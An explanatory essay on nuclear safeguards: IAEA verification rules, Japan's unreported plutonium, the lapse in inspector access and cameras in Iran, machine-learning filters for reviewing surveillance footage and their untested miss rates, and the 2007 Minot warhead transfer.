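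Paragraph 19 covers the case where inspectors cannot do their checks. If the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, finds that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", it may report the country to the UN Security Council without establishing that a diversion took place. Otherwise, a government could protect itself by locking out the inspectors and then arguing that they had found nothing. Before reporting a country, the Board must consider how much assurance the existing checks provide and give the government every reasonable opportunity to provide more.

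### Uses that take material out of inspection

Some parts of the agreement do depend on use, and a false statement about use could remove material from the inspectors' view.

| Provision | What the government states | What a false statement could hide | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption (paragraphs 36 to 38) | The material is in an instrument or a recoverable non-nuclear use, or belongs to a small exempted stock | Material outside routine inspection | Limits on the small stock; safeguards return if someone stores or processes exempted material with other nuclear material |
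| Termination for non-nuclear use (13 and 35) | The material is going into a product such as an alloy or a ceramic | Material that leaves the accounts for good | The agency must agree that nobody could practicably recover it |
| Non-application during military use (14) | The material is for a permitted military activity, such as fuelling a submarine | Any amount, at any enrichment, for years | The government reports total quantity and composition, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use |

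The limits on the small exempted stock are strictest for the most dangerous material. A country may exempt 1 kg of plutonium, an eighth of a significant quantity. Enriched uranium counts towards the same kilogram, according to a formula. At 20% enrichment or above, its weight is multiplied by its enrichment, so a country with no other exempted material could exempt 1.67 kg of uranium at 60%. Below 20%, the multiplier is five times the square of the enrichment. For uranium at 5% this gives

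5 × 0.05² = 0.0125

and the limit becomes 80 kg. For natural uranium it is ten tonnes, a full significant quantity.

The exemptions in paragraph 36 have no overall limit. One is for plutonium with more than 80% plutonium-238, an isotope whose high heat output makes it useful for powering spacecraft. An instrument can test whether material qualifies, because the exemption depends on the material's isotopes, not its intended use.

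Termination also relies on a physical test. Before safeguards on a batch of ceramics containing uranium can end, the agency must agree that extracting the uranium is impracticable, even if the government promises never to do it. This test is a better safeguard than the promise, but it leaves room for error because whether recovery is practicable depends partly on how much someone will spend, and a weapons programme would spend more than a scrap dealer.

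Military use is the hardest case, because the agency neither approves the activity nor receives classified information about it. Suppose a navy withdraws fuel containing 500 kg of uranium-235 and returns spent fuel containing 350 kg twenty years later. The reactor may have consumed the missing 150 kg, which is six significant quantities. To check whether it did, inspectors would need to know how much energy the reactor had produced, and a navy is likely to keep that secret.

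A smaller gap concerns uranium at an early stage of processing. Governments must report exporting or importing it unless the buyer wants it for "specifically non-nuclear purposes", so if both governments gave that reason falsely, neither would file a report. The gap closes once the uranium is pure enough for enrichment or making fuel, because full safeguards then apply whatever its stated use.

### Declared uses in the Euratom Treaty

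The European Union has a second inspectorate that takes more account of purpose. Under Article 77 of the Euratom Treaty of 1957, the European Commission must satisfy itself that users do not divert nuclear material from the uses they have declared. A company that declares uranium as fuel for a research reactor and then uses it to make medical isotopes has departed from its declaration, even though both uses are peaceful. Under INFCIRC/153, the same change would not count as diversion as long as the country reported the material's movements correctly.

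The Euratom wording gives the declared purpose legal weight, but inspectors have no instrument that can detect purpose, so they still have to compare records, buildings and material. A company that declares a false use and keeps the uranium in the declared building could satisfy them until it moves or processes the uranium. The treaty also has its own military gap, because Article 84 excludes material that a member state is processing for defence.

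### Japan's 640 kilograms

An official can misstate how material is being used without intending to hide it. In March 2011, workers loaded fresh mixed-oxide fuel containing 640 kg of plutonium into the Genkai-3 reactor in southern Japan. The reactor did not restart, and workers removed the fuel two years later, still unirradiated. Japan left the plutonium out of its declarations to the IAEA for the end of 2011 and 2012, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *An error in Japan's civilian plutonium declarations* (2014).

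An official at the Japan Atomic Energy Commission told The Japan Times (2014) that fuel in an offline reactor was exempt from reporting. The Japan Times later reported that the commission considered fuel inside a reactor to be "being used". That reasoning treats the fuel's location as proof of its use. Plutonium in fresh fuel is much easier to handle and extract than plutonium in spent fuel, and it remains so if the fuel is loaded into a reactor that never runs.

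The omitted 640 kg of plutonium amounted to 80 significant quantities, about 40% of the 1,599 kg in fresh fuel at Japan's power plants. Japan had declared 959 kg. Masafumi Takubo, a member of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, noticed the discrepancy. The panel's *MOX fuel in Japan* (2014) also shows it with a simple balance from public records. Japan had received 4,390 kg of plutonium in MOX fuel by 2013 and irradiated 1,888 kg, which leaves about 2,500 kg of fresh material, including the 640 kg.

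Japan made these declarations under a voluntary 1997 agreement, separately from the accounting reports its safeguards agreement requires, so the omission does not show that inspectors had lost track of the fuel. *Japan's 2013 plutonium report* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2014) records that Japan restored the 640 kg to its figures for the end of 2013. A computer applying the commission's rule would have left out the same fuel every year until someone questioned the rule.

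### Cameras in Iran, 2021 and 2022

In Iran, the problem has been access more than classification. The *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency* has been in force since May 1974. A 2015 deal with six world powers added monitoring, including cameras in workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the additional measures.

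Under a temporary arrangement, the cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and would release them only if the United States lifted its sanctions. The arrangement also depended on maintenance visits, because a camera stops recording when its memory fills or its power supply fails, and inspectors can't detect this without visiting it. Later in 2021, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Board that Iran had not responded to requests for access to the equipment. According to Crisis Group, he said this was seriously compromising the agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge.

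In June 2022, after the Board criticised Iran over undeclared nuclear material, Iran removed 27 of the cameras. Until then, the agency could hope to close the gap, because complete and genuine recordings are still useful years later. Iran had no recordings from these cameras to hand over for the period after their removal. The cameras that served the basic safeguards agreement stayed, and inspectors continued to measure Iran's declared uranium.

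The loss therefore affected centrifuges more than uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026), a report to the Board, states that the agency cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has, because inspectors have had no access to the workshops since February 2021. A centrifuge contains no nuclear material when it leaves the workshop, so it does not appear in a material balance, but an unknown number of them could enrich uranium at a site inspectors have never seen.

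### The uranium after June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities, and on 22 June the United States struck three of them. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. Its last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is for 13 June. The table covers the 9,040.5 kg of uranium in uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process as a gas. Another 834.4 kg was in other forms.

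| Enrichment | Uranium | Most uranium-235 it could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg |

The 60% material makes up about 5% of the uranium in the table and about 40% of the uranium-235. It contains 265 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material. The agency had to estimate the other 8 kg from Iranian information and the plants' past operating records.

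Some research reactors have run on highly enriched uranium, so *The Times of Israel*'s report *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* goes too far in asserting that uranium enriched to 60% has no peaceful purpose. But Iran's research reactor in Tehran uses 20% fuel, and the IAEA reports that no other country that has renounced nuclear weapons under the treaty has accumulated uranium at 60%. The enrichment level is good reason to be suspicious of Iran's purpose, but under paragraph 28 inspectors would still have to find and measure the uranium even if Iran had a convincing civilian use for it.

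Inspectors should normally verify such material every month. The IAEA told Iran in a letter of 30 July 2025 that the check was already overdue (summarised in IAEA, 2025). By the start of December 2026, more than 17 months had passed since the attacks began.

Some inspections resumed, and by February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, apart from a power plant under construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped work a second time. Since then, inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June, September and October. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of Grossi's report of 13 November, states that Iran refused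 access to every other site the agency asked to visit.

One refusal concerns a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 and inspectors have never visited. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began, and still does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Under a rule that Iran stopped applying in 2021, countries must send design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. An older version required it only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

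Sada El-Balad's *مصير مجهول لليورانيوم*, an Egyptian account of the agency's annual findings for 2025, reports that inspectors concluded that declared material at Iran's undamaged facilities had remained in peaceful activities. They drew no conclusion about the material at the bombed facilities, which included the highly enriched uranium. Because the positive finding excludes that stock, it is very little help in judging the risk of a weapon.

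Neither part of the conclusion covers undeclared material. The agency addresses that in what it calls a "broader conclusion", which requires the wider access provided by a further agreement, the Additional Protocol. The European Union told the Board in June 2026 that the agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 countries. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021.

### Iran's case and the agency's

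Iran argues that it cannot open bombed facilities while the attackers threaten to return. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the agency, told the Board in September that safe access was "materially impossible". He cited two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, on events that make a treaty impossible to perform or fundamentally change its circumstances. He also pointed out that the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons. He argued that the attackers caused the loss of continuity of knowledge and that Iran cannot be held responsible for it. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that he repeated this argument in November, saying that blaming Iran would reverse cause and effect.

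Iran also fears that inspections would help its enemies choose targets. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that Iran accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel. In November the US government offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran objected that the money could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

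The agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but maintains that Iran may not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes Grossi as saying that inspectors are ready to return at short notice and proposing that Iran start with "gradual measures". The United States, Britain, France and Germany more bluntly accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*.

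Iran's argument has merit for the bombed sites. Inspectors cannot measure uranium in a tunnel during an air raid, and a declaration of its exact location would help anyone planning another strike. The argument is much weaker for the undamaged facilities. Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April 2026 and still let inspectors in in early June. It has also withheld a written report on the bombed facilities and their uranium. Providing that report would not endanger inspectors, although Iran would have to trust the agency to keep it secret.

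INFCIRC/153 covers emergencies like this. If a government decides that unusual circumstances require longer limits on access, paragraph 76 requires it to promptly make arrangements with the agency so that inspectors can still do their job. Iran and the agency agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution demanding more information. Grossi has since suggested reviving it in revised form.

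The two sides also disagree about what the Board needs to prove. In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Najafi objected that a finding of non-compliance needs verifiable evidence of a breach, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of even "one gram". The agency does not claim to have found a diversion. But under paragraph 19 the Board may refer a state to the Council when the agency cannot verify that no diversion took place, so the lack of a proven diversion does not settle the matter in Iran's favour.

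The dispute began before the war. The Board had already made a paragraph 19 finding on 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes, and had found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and activities at several locations. Iran rejected the concerns behind that finding. Its Permanent Mission in Vienna argued in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that the absence of any evidence of military diversion confirmed that the programme was peaceful. Paragraph 19 is designed to prevent this inference, since inspectors who cannot look will also find no evidence.

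In a memorandum of 17 June 2026, the American and Iranian presidents agreed that a final settlement would decide what happened to the uranium. One option was to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of the attacked sites until it condemned the attacks, according to JNS's *Iran*.

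### Why a camera cannot fill the gap

Continuity of knowledge consists of a measurement of what is present at the start and an unbroken record of what has changed since. Inspectors measure a cylinder of uranium, seal it and point a camera at it. A month later, if the seal is intact and the camera shows nobody touching the cylinder, they can rely on the old measurement. If the record stops, they can no longer rely on that measurement to tell them what is there now.

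If Iran switched every camera back on tomorrow, the footage would show who entered the Isfahan tunnels from then on, but not whether a lorry had removed ten cylinders the previous summer. If one had, the cameras might reliably monitor an empty store for years.

Iran may well have moved some of the uranium to protect it from attack, rather than for any purpose related to weapons. On the day the attacks began, its foreign minister told the agency that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials", according to the IAEA (2025). Grossi replied the same day that Iran must declare any transfer. In June 2026 he described a "widespread impression" that the highly enriched uranium was still where it had been before the war, which is much weaker evidence than a measurement.

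To restart the record, inspectors need a new baseline measurement. They would have to receive an inventory from Iran, find the cylinders, identify and weigh them, measure the enrichment and apply new seals. A camera that lost power in June 2025 has no footage of the months that followed, but any old seal that survived the bombing unbroken could help, because it needs no electricity and is evidence that its container has stayed closed.

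The new measurement may not settle the matter. If inspectors found 400 kg of the 60% uranium, the missing 40.9 kg would contain up to 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost a significant quantity. Iran might say that the bombs had burst some cylinders. That could be true, and inspectors could look for the uranium compounds that uranium hexafluoride leaves behind when it reacts with moisture in the air. But measuring uranium spread through rubble is far less accurate than weighing a cylinder. An accidental loss of less than a tenth of the stock could therefore leave inspectors unable to rule out that Iran had kept enough material for a bomb.

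Finding all 440.9 kg would not by itself show that Iran had removed none of it. Iran could in principle have taken some and replaced it by enriching part of its 8,599.6 kg of less enriched hexafluoride in centrifuges that nobody has counted. Inspectors would need to check the whole stock at about the same time. They would also have to estimate how much enrichment work Iran could have done during the gap, which depends on the centrifuge records missing from 2021 onwards. This does not make the scenario likely. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports that in October Grossi saw no sign of attempts to repair or rebuild the damaged plants.

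At Bushehr, safeguards work is following the normal order. The plant's operators expect to move spent fuel into a new dry store in 2027, and in October 2026 inspectors prepared to verify the fuel before the move. The fuel will be hard to measure again once it is inside heavy containers, so the agency needs a good measurement first and can then rely on seals and surveillance.

### Monitoring that needs consent

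INFCIRC/153 gives inspectors the right to make independent measurements, but under paragraph 75 they may install their own equipment and apply seals only where the government has agreed. Even then, a camera sits in the government's building and usually runs on its electricity. The government can stop the camera without faking what it records or breaking its encryption. In 2022 Iran openly had the inspectors' cameras taken down.

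An open refusal gives the agency some information. A camera that goes dark at a known time raises an alarm at once, and a government secretly diverting material might prefer to keep the cameras running and try to deceive the agency. But the alarm is ambiguous, like a fence alarm, because Iran cites wartime security for keeping inspectors out and a country hiding a weapons programme could do the same. An officer at Y-12 could drive out to check a fence alarm, whereas the IAEA can go and look only if Iran lets it in.

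If the cameras in the Iranian workshops had transmitted their recordings directly to Vienna from February 2021, the agency would have had everything up to the removal in June 2022, and Iran could not have used the recordings to bargain. That would have shortened the gap in the agency's knowledge of centrifuges by about 16 months. But Iran would have had to agree to the transmission, and a government that expects air strikes has a strong reason not to send live pictures of its nuclear facilities abroad. Software that reviews camera images faster would not have helped with the period after the removal, because there were no images to review.

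Commercial satellites can photograph a site without the state's consent, and the agency has relied on them to observe the bombed sites. In early 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. They also showed activity at the enrichment sites of Natanz and Fordow, but the agency said that without access it could not confirm "the nature and the purpose of the activities". An image of a lorry at a tunnel entrance may not show whether it is bringing concrete to repair the roof or taking uranium away.

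## AI that reviews inspectors' surveillance images

Inspectors have too few pictures from Iran, but elsewhere they have more than they can comfortably review. If each of the IAEA's nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras took a picture every five minutes, they would produce about 147 million a year. Nearly all would show an empty hall or the same containers as the previous picture. Inspectors have to find the few that show someone moving nuclear material, because a camera preserves continuity of knowledge only if somebody checks its recordings.

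The IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's inspectorate, have both turned to machine learning to review surveillance images. The programs can eliminate almost all of the viewing an inspector would otherwise do, but it is much harder to show that they never filter out an important image.

### From motion detection to trained models

For more than two decades, inspectors reviewed footage with a program called GARS. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello et al., 2021) describes its replacement. NGSR plays recordings from several cameras in sync, so a reviewer can follow an object through the relevant areas, and it uses motion detection to find changes.

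A motion detector flags any change in the picture, so a worker with a mop, a flickering lamp or a moving crane can each add an event that the inspector has to review.

A trained model can instead look for a particular object. The IAEA's developers started with casks, the heavy shielded containers that carry spent fuel. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (2021) reports that a model Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues developed with two American laboratories reached a "mean average precision" of 92.9% on 475 surveillance images. This score combines the share of casks the model found with the share of its detections that were correct, so it is not the percentage of casks found.

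The score also applies to single pictures, while an inspector cares about whole events. Suppose a cask stays in view for ten pictures, and the model has a 70% chance of recognising it in each. If the errors were independent, the model would miss the cask in all ten only about six times in a million. But if it fails because the cask is a new colour or a crane blocks the view, it will probably fail in all ten, so the extra pictures help little and the chance of missing the event stays close to 30%.

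By 2024 the agency had a system for CANDU power plants, a Canadian design. It looks for casks moving from the cooling ponds to dry storage, because footage of these transfers takes inspectors particularly long to review. Servers process transmitted camera images, mark possible cask movements in NGSR and can fill in part of the inspector's report in advance. In *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024) found the system far more accurate in tests than motion detection. They all work for the IAEA, so this is the developers' own assessment. They describe the software as decision support, because inspectors still have to interpret each event.

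### How the Next Generation Model Trainer works

A model that recognises casks at one plant may be useless at another, where inspectors need to watch a different container or a hatch in the floor. Developers would normally collect thousands of labelled pictures for each task. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues, in *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance*, explain that this would take too much effort, and that inspectorates cannot outsource the labelling because the pictures are sensitive. To address the shortage, Wolfart, Casado Coscolla and Sequeira (2022), in *Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review*, added computer-generated pictures to a small number of real ones and got promising results in a laboratory.

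These researchers all worked with or for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The centre's current tool, the Next Generation Model Trainer, lets inspectors themselves train the models. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

Each model covers one camera and one area of its view, for example a hatch that every cask must pass through. A large vision model, which its developers have already trained on other images, converts each picture into a list of numbers. Pictures with similar contents get similar numbers. A small classifier then uses the numbers to answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a cask in the hatch. The simplest classifier of this kind calculates a score:

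score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the numbers that describe the picture, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A score above a chosen threshold means yes. If the vision model produces 500 numbers per picture, training sets only 501 values, so a few hundred labelled pictures may be enough.

The inspector supplies the labels, and active learning reduces how many the model needs. *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (2019), a paper on wildlife cameras, describes the usual procedure. The model trains on a small random set of labelled pictures, selects more for a person to label, and trains again, until it is accurate enough or the person has labelled an agreed number. It often selects the pictures it classifies with the least confidence. If it gives three pictures a 2%, 51% and 97% chance of showing a cask, the inspector's label for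 the 51% picture is likely to improve the model most.

Selecting only the images the program is uncertain about misses its confident mistakes. The program might estimate a 2% chance that an image shows a cask when there is one under a tarpaulin. It would then not select the image for review, so the inspector would never correct the mistake. Adding some randomly chosen images would help, although they may not include a rare object.

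Label propagation saves more work by applying an inspector's answer about one picture to similar pictures. If a cask stands in the hatch for an hour and the camera takes a picture every five minutes, one answer can label all 12 pictures, or mislabel them all if it is wrong.

These models benefit from being narrow, because finding a cask in one hatch from a fixed camera is much easier than recognising suspicious activity in any nuclear plant. But an inspectorate with 1,400 cameras and two areas per camera would have to maintain 2,800 models. It would need to retest a model whenever someone moved the camera, changed the lighting or introduced a new type of cask.

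A correct detection by the AI shows only that a cask was in the hatch when the image was taken. The inspector still has to check whether the operator declared the movement and where the cask went next.

### What a 98% reduction measures

According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool can cut the number of events that need close manual review over six months from 700 to 11, a 98% reduction. At two minutes per event, review time would fall from more than 23 hours to 22 minutes. Euratom's inspectors are introducing the tool at nuclear sites across the EU.

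The centre also claims that the tool still spots "everything that matters", but its announcement gives no count of missed events. The announcement describes long testing with inspectors, and Casado-Coscolla and colleagues ran a validation campaign at the inspectorates. The paper's authors include employees of both Euratom and the IAEA, who know better than most outsiders what an inspector needs to see but were also judging a tool they had helped to develop.

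The 98% figure measures only how much work the tool saves. Suppose 11 of the 700 events were relevant. A program that kept 11 events at random would also cut the work by 98%, but it would have an 84% chance of discarding every relevant one. To distinguish the random program from a perfect filter, someone has to know which events were relevant and count how many of those the program kept.

Even a perfect score on 11 relevant events would be weak evidence. If a filter misses a proportion p of relevant events and its errors are independent, its chance of getting through 11 without a miss is (1 − p)¹¹. The highest miss rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

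(1 − p)¹¹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 24%

A filter that misses nearly one relevant event in four would therefore pass the test about once in 20 attempts. Lowering the upper limit on the miss rate to 1% would take about 300 relevant events without a miss, the same number as for the staged intrusions at a fence. If the filter missed one event, the testers would need about 470 in total. This example only illustrates the statistics, and the true miss rate of the Joint Research Centre's tool could be far lower.

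A single camera with 11 relevant events every six months would need nearly 14 years to record 300. Testers could collect about that many in six months by combining events from 27 cameras, but the limit on the miss rate would then apply to the average of 27 different models. If 26 models were perfect and the last missed a fifth of its events, the average miss rate would be only 0.7%. The faulty model would also have a 9% chance of missing none of its 11 events. Testers therefore need to add older footage or staged movements for each camera, especially those that monitor the most dangerous material.

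The test events also have to resemble the ones inspectors are worried about. Most relevant events on file are presumably transfers that the operator declared. A government that wanted to divert spent fuel could use an unfamiliar container, block part of the camera's view or move the fuel during routine maintenance. A filter could recognise all 300 declared transfers in a test and still miss a diversion like this.

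### Searching with words

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States have built tools that let a reviewer search surveillance images with a text prompt. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) uses multimodal foundation models, which are large models trained on pictures and text together. These models can convert pictures and phrases into numbers on the same scale, so a program can look for pictures whose numbers are close to those for a phrase such as "forklift carrying a steel drum".

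The reviewer does not have to train a classifier first, and can search for things nobody expected when the camera was installed. An inspector investigating a seal found broken in March, for example, could search images from the previous months for ladders, cutting tools or people near the container.

Puyleart and colleagues tried their toolkit at a training exercise, where they also collected images that resemble real safeguards footage. The computer searched for objects overnight, and the researchers presented the results on the last day. The audience liked the text prompts. Their approval is good evidence that inspectors would be willing to use the tool, but it does not show how many relevant pictures a search misses.

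| Method | What people supply | What the reviewer gets | How a relevant event could go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion detection | The areas to watch | Every change in those areas | The reviewer overlooks it among hundreds of harmless changes |
| IAEA cask models | Labelled pictures of casks | Possible cask movements | The material leaves in something other than a cask |
| Next Generation Model Trainer | Yes-or-no labels for one camera and area | Periods when the activity may have occurred | The classifier confidently answers no |
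| FatCat | A description in words | Pictures that match it | Nobody thinks of the right description |

Text search can also leave most of the footage unseen. A camera that takes a picture every five minutes produces about 52,600 pictures in six months. An inspector who looks through the best 200 matches has seen 0.4% of them and has no particular reason to open the rest, although they remain available.

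### The IAEA's limits on AI

In January 2025 the IAEA's safeguards department held a workshop in Vienna with 30 outside experts. According to the IAEA's summary report, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, AI already helps the agency prioritise public information and review surveillance footage, but it cannot replace inspectors and analysts, "nor recommend safeguards conclusions". The participants wanted people to validate AI's output and keep control of the findings.

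A disclaimer leaves responsibility for these views with the participants, so the report is not binding policy. The agency's leaders have since taken a similar position. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes SGAi, an initiative started by the agency's safeguards department to find uses for AI, with policies and procedures for responsible use. In 2026 Rafael Grossi, the director general, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the agency's AI comes with "human-in-the-loop guarantees" and that it would never do anything without "the critical eye of our experts". He may have earlier denied rumours that the agency blindly followed an AI platform's conclusions, including about Iran, according to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), a machine-written summary that carries a warning about possible errors.

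The workshop's "cannot" could mean that today's programs are not good enough, or that the agency should not let any program recommend a conclusion. Better programs would remove only the first objection. The participants described AI as moving from a tool towards an autonomous agent. The second objection is about who answers for an accusation. A government facing referral to the Security Council will want to question the evidence, and it could easily dispute a score from a model that nobody can fully explain. Surveillance images have an advantage because an inspector can show the government the picture without having to defend the score that led to it.

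Grossi argues for using AI mainly because of staffing. He told NDTV that nuclear power is growing and that nobody can expect the agency to hire 50 more inspectors each time a new reactor starts up. India alone plans to expand its nuclear capacity from about 8 gigawatts to 100 in the next 21 years, although IAEA safeguards cover only part of its programme. The agency's planning document cites a growing workload and strained budgets, and lists tools for advanced analysis, including AI, among the 17 capabilities that most need outside support.

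People would probably not watch all the extra footage carefully without software, which is a good reason to automate some of the review. Human reviewers also miss things, so it would be unfair to expect the filter to be perfect. A fair trial would have some inspectors review a set of footage with the filter and others review the same footage without it, then compare both groups' results with a reference list that several careful reviewers compiled together.

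Some of the hours that a filter saves should go towards checking the filter. A shortage of inspectors makes it tempting to spend all of those hours on other work, but it doesn't make the filter more accurate.

### Control over events that nobody sees

As with a filter on fence alarms, nobody can correct a mistake about an event that the software has hidden. The Joint Research Centre promises inspectors "full control over the outcomes of the review", but they have it only for the 11 events they see. If they find that all 11 match the operator's declarations and report that nothing else happened, they are relying on the software's rejection of the other 689 events as part of the evidence for their conclusion.

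Other uses of AI in inspections keep the person closer to the evidence. *AI/ML applications for Nuclear Material and Control at snl* (Evans, 2024) describes INSPECTA, a prototype digital assistant that helps inspectors to verify seals and can recognise printed text and speech. The inspector is standing in front of the seal and can reread its number if INSPECTA misreads it.

Inspectors can find some of the events the software misses by comparing its output with the operator's declarations. If the operator declares a cask transfer on Tuesday and the software shows none, the inspector knows to watch Tuesday's footage. The comparison cannot reveal a missed transfer that the operator did not declare, which is the kind safeguards exist to catch. Detecting it would then depend on a seal, a radiation detector or a later measurement.

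Inspectors can also review a random sample of the rejected events. In the Joint Research Centre's example, a 10% sample of the 689 rejected events would be 69, so the inspector would review 80 events instead of 11. At two minutes each, this would take two hours and 40 minutes, which is still 89% less than reviewing all 700. If the filter had rejected one relevant event, the sample would have only a 10% chance of including it.

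Sampling is much better at revealing a faulty filter than at recovering a particular event. If 100 such cameras recorded 1,100 relevant events and the filters missed 2% of them, or 22, checking a tenth of the rejected events would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 22. If it found one, the inspectorate would know that it had a problem and could review the suspect cameras in full. It would have to choose the sample itself and keep the choice secret, because a government that knew which hours would go unchecked could exploit them.

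Before the review starts, inspectors choose the areas, supply the labels and can lower the classifier's threshold. If a lower threshold flagged 70 events instead of 11, the tool would still save 90% of the work. A missed diversion matters far more than two hours of an inspector's time, so an inspectorate has good reason to accept the extra events.

Lowering the threshold would not help detect a broken camera. A black picture contains no cask, so "no cask" is the correct classification, and a filter that detects only casks could reject weeks of useless footage without alerting anyone. The inspectorate needs a separate check that each camera is working and has a clear view. Workshop participants suggested that AI could help detect malfunctions in surveillance equipment, which would have been useful at Y-12.

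A program can also learn what a camera's ordinary pictures look like and flag those that differ. It needs no examples of diversion, and it might flag the cask under the tarpaulin because the hall doesn't usually have a tarpaulin in it. It would also flag every new ladder and scaffold. An inspectorate could run it alongside the classifiers at the most sensitive sites and accept a longer list of images to review.

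If the inspectorate keeps all the original footage, inspectors who become suspicious later can still watch an event that the AI rejected, or search the footage with a better program. But if they first watch the recording a year later, they could prove that a diversion took place only long after the agency had missed its chance to give a timely warning.

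## Mistaking one item for another: the Minot warheads and identification by radiation

A picture of a closed container shows where it went but not what was in it. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota attached six cruise missiles to a B-52 bomber, believing they carried dummy payloads. All six contained nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them more than 1,400 miles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), Senator Carl Levin said that nobody missed the warheads for over 36 hours.

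### How the warheads left the store

The Air Force was transferring cruise missiles from Minot to Barksdale. Technicians at Minot removed the warheads, fitted inert payloads and sent the missiles south under the wings of B-52s. Each wing carried a pylon, a rack that holds six missiles.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a panel that advises the Pentagon, traces the error to a change of plan. Staff replaced one of the two scheduled pylons with another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. They entered the change in the movement plan, but not in the internal documents that crews used each day. The crews therefore collected a pylon that was on the old list and still had its warheads.

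Armed and unarmed missiles look the same from the outside. To tell them apart, someone has to look through a small window in each missile and check the markings on the payload. *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012), a study for the Air Force's university, reports that the rules prohibited storing the two kinds together until at least 1992, and that nobody had recorded when this changed. Crews used to mark unarmed pylons with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones. By 2007, according to the Defense Science Board, Minot was using a single sheet of paper placed somewhere on the pylon.

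The table combines the checks that the three official accounts describe.

| Who | What they should have done | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout crew, which opens the store | Verify every payload inside before any other work began | Did not verify properly, while the trailer was already being hitched up |
| Deputy maintenance chief | Report any discrepancy | Noticed that the pylon's number was wrong but did not tell a supervisor |
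| Munitions scheduling office | Verify the pylon's status before permitting the move | Permitted the move without verifying |
| Convoy crew | Verify the payloads before towing | Towed the pylon without verifying |
| Aircraft crew chief | Verify the payloads before accepting them | Signed without checking |
| Radar navigator | Check every missile on both pylons | Checked one missile, on the unarmed pylon |
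| Aircraft commander | Confirm that the crew had checked every missile, and log it | Did neither |

The accounts disagree about whether the crew chief was required to check for warheads. The Defense Science Board says the check was required and that the same checklist applied whatever the missiles carried. Spencer and colleagues write that no technical order required it, because everyone expected a non-nuclear flight. If they are right, the crew chief had to look for warheads only if someone already thought the missiles carried them.

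Because of the mistake, the Air Force also did not add the security at Minot that it normally places around an aircraft carrying nuclear weapons, and the bomber then stood unguarded at Barksdale for nine hours. A crew there discovered the warheads when it came to tow the missiles away, followed the checklist and looked through the missiles' windows. This crew also expected inert payloads, but the procedure worked because they followed it.

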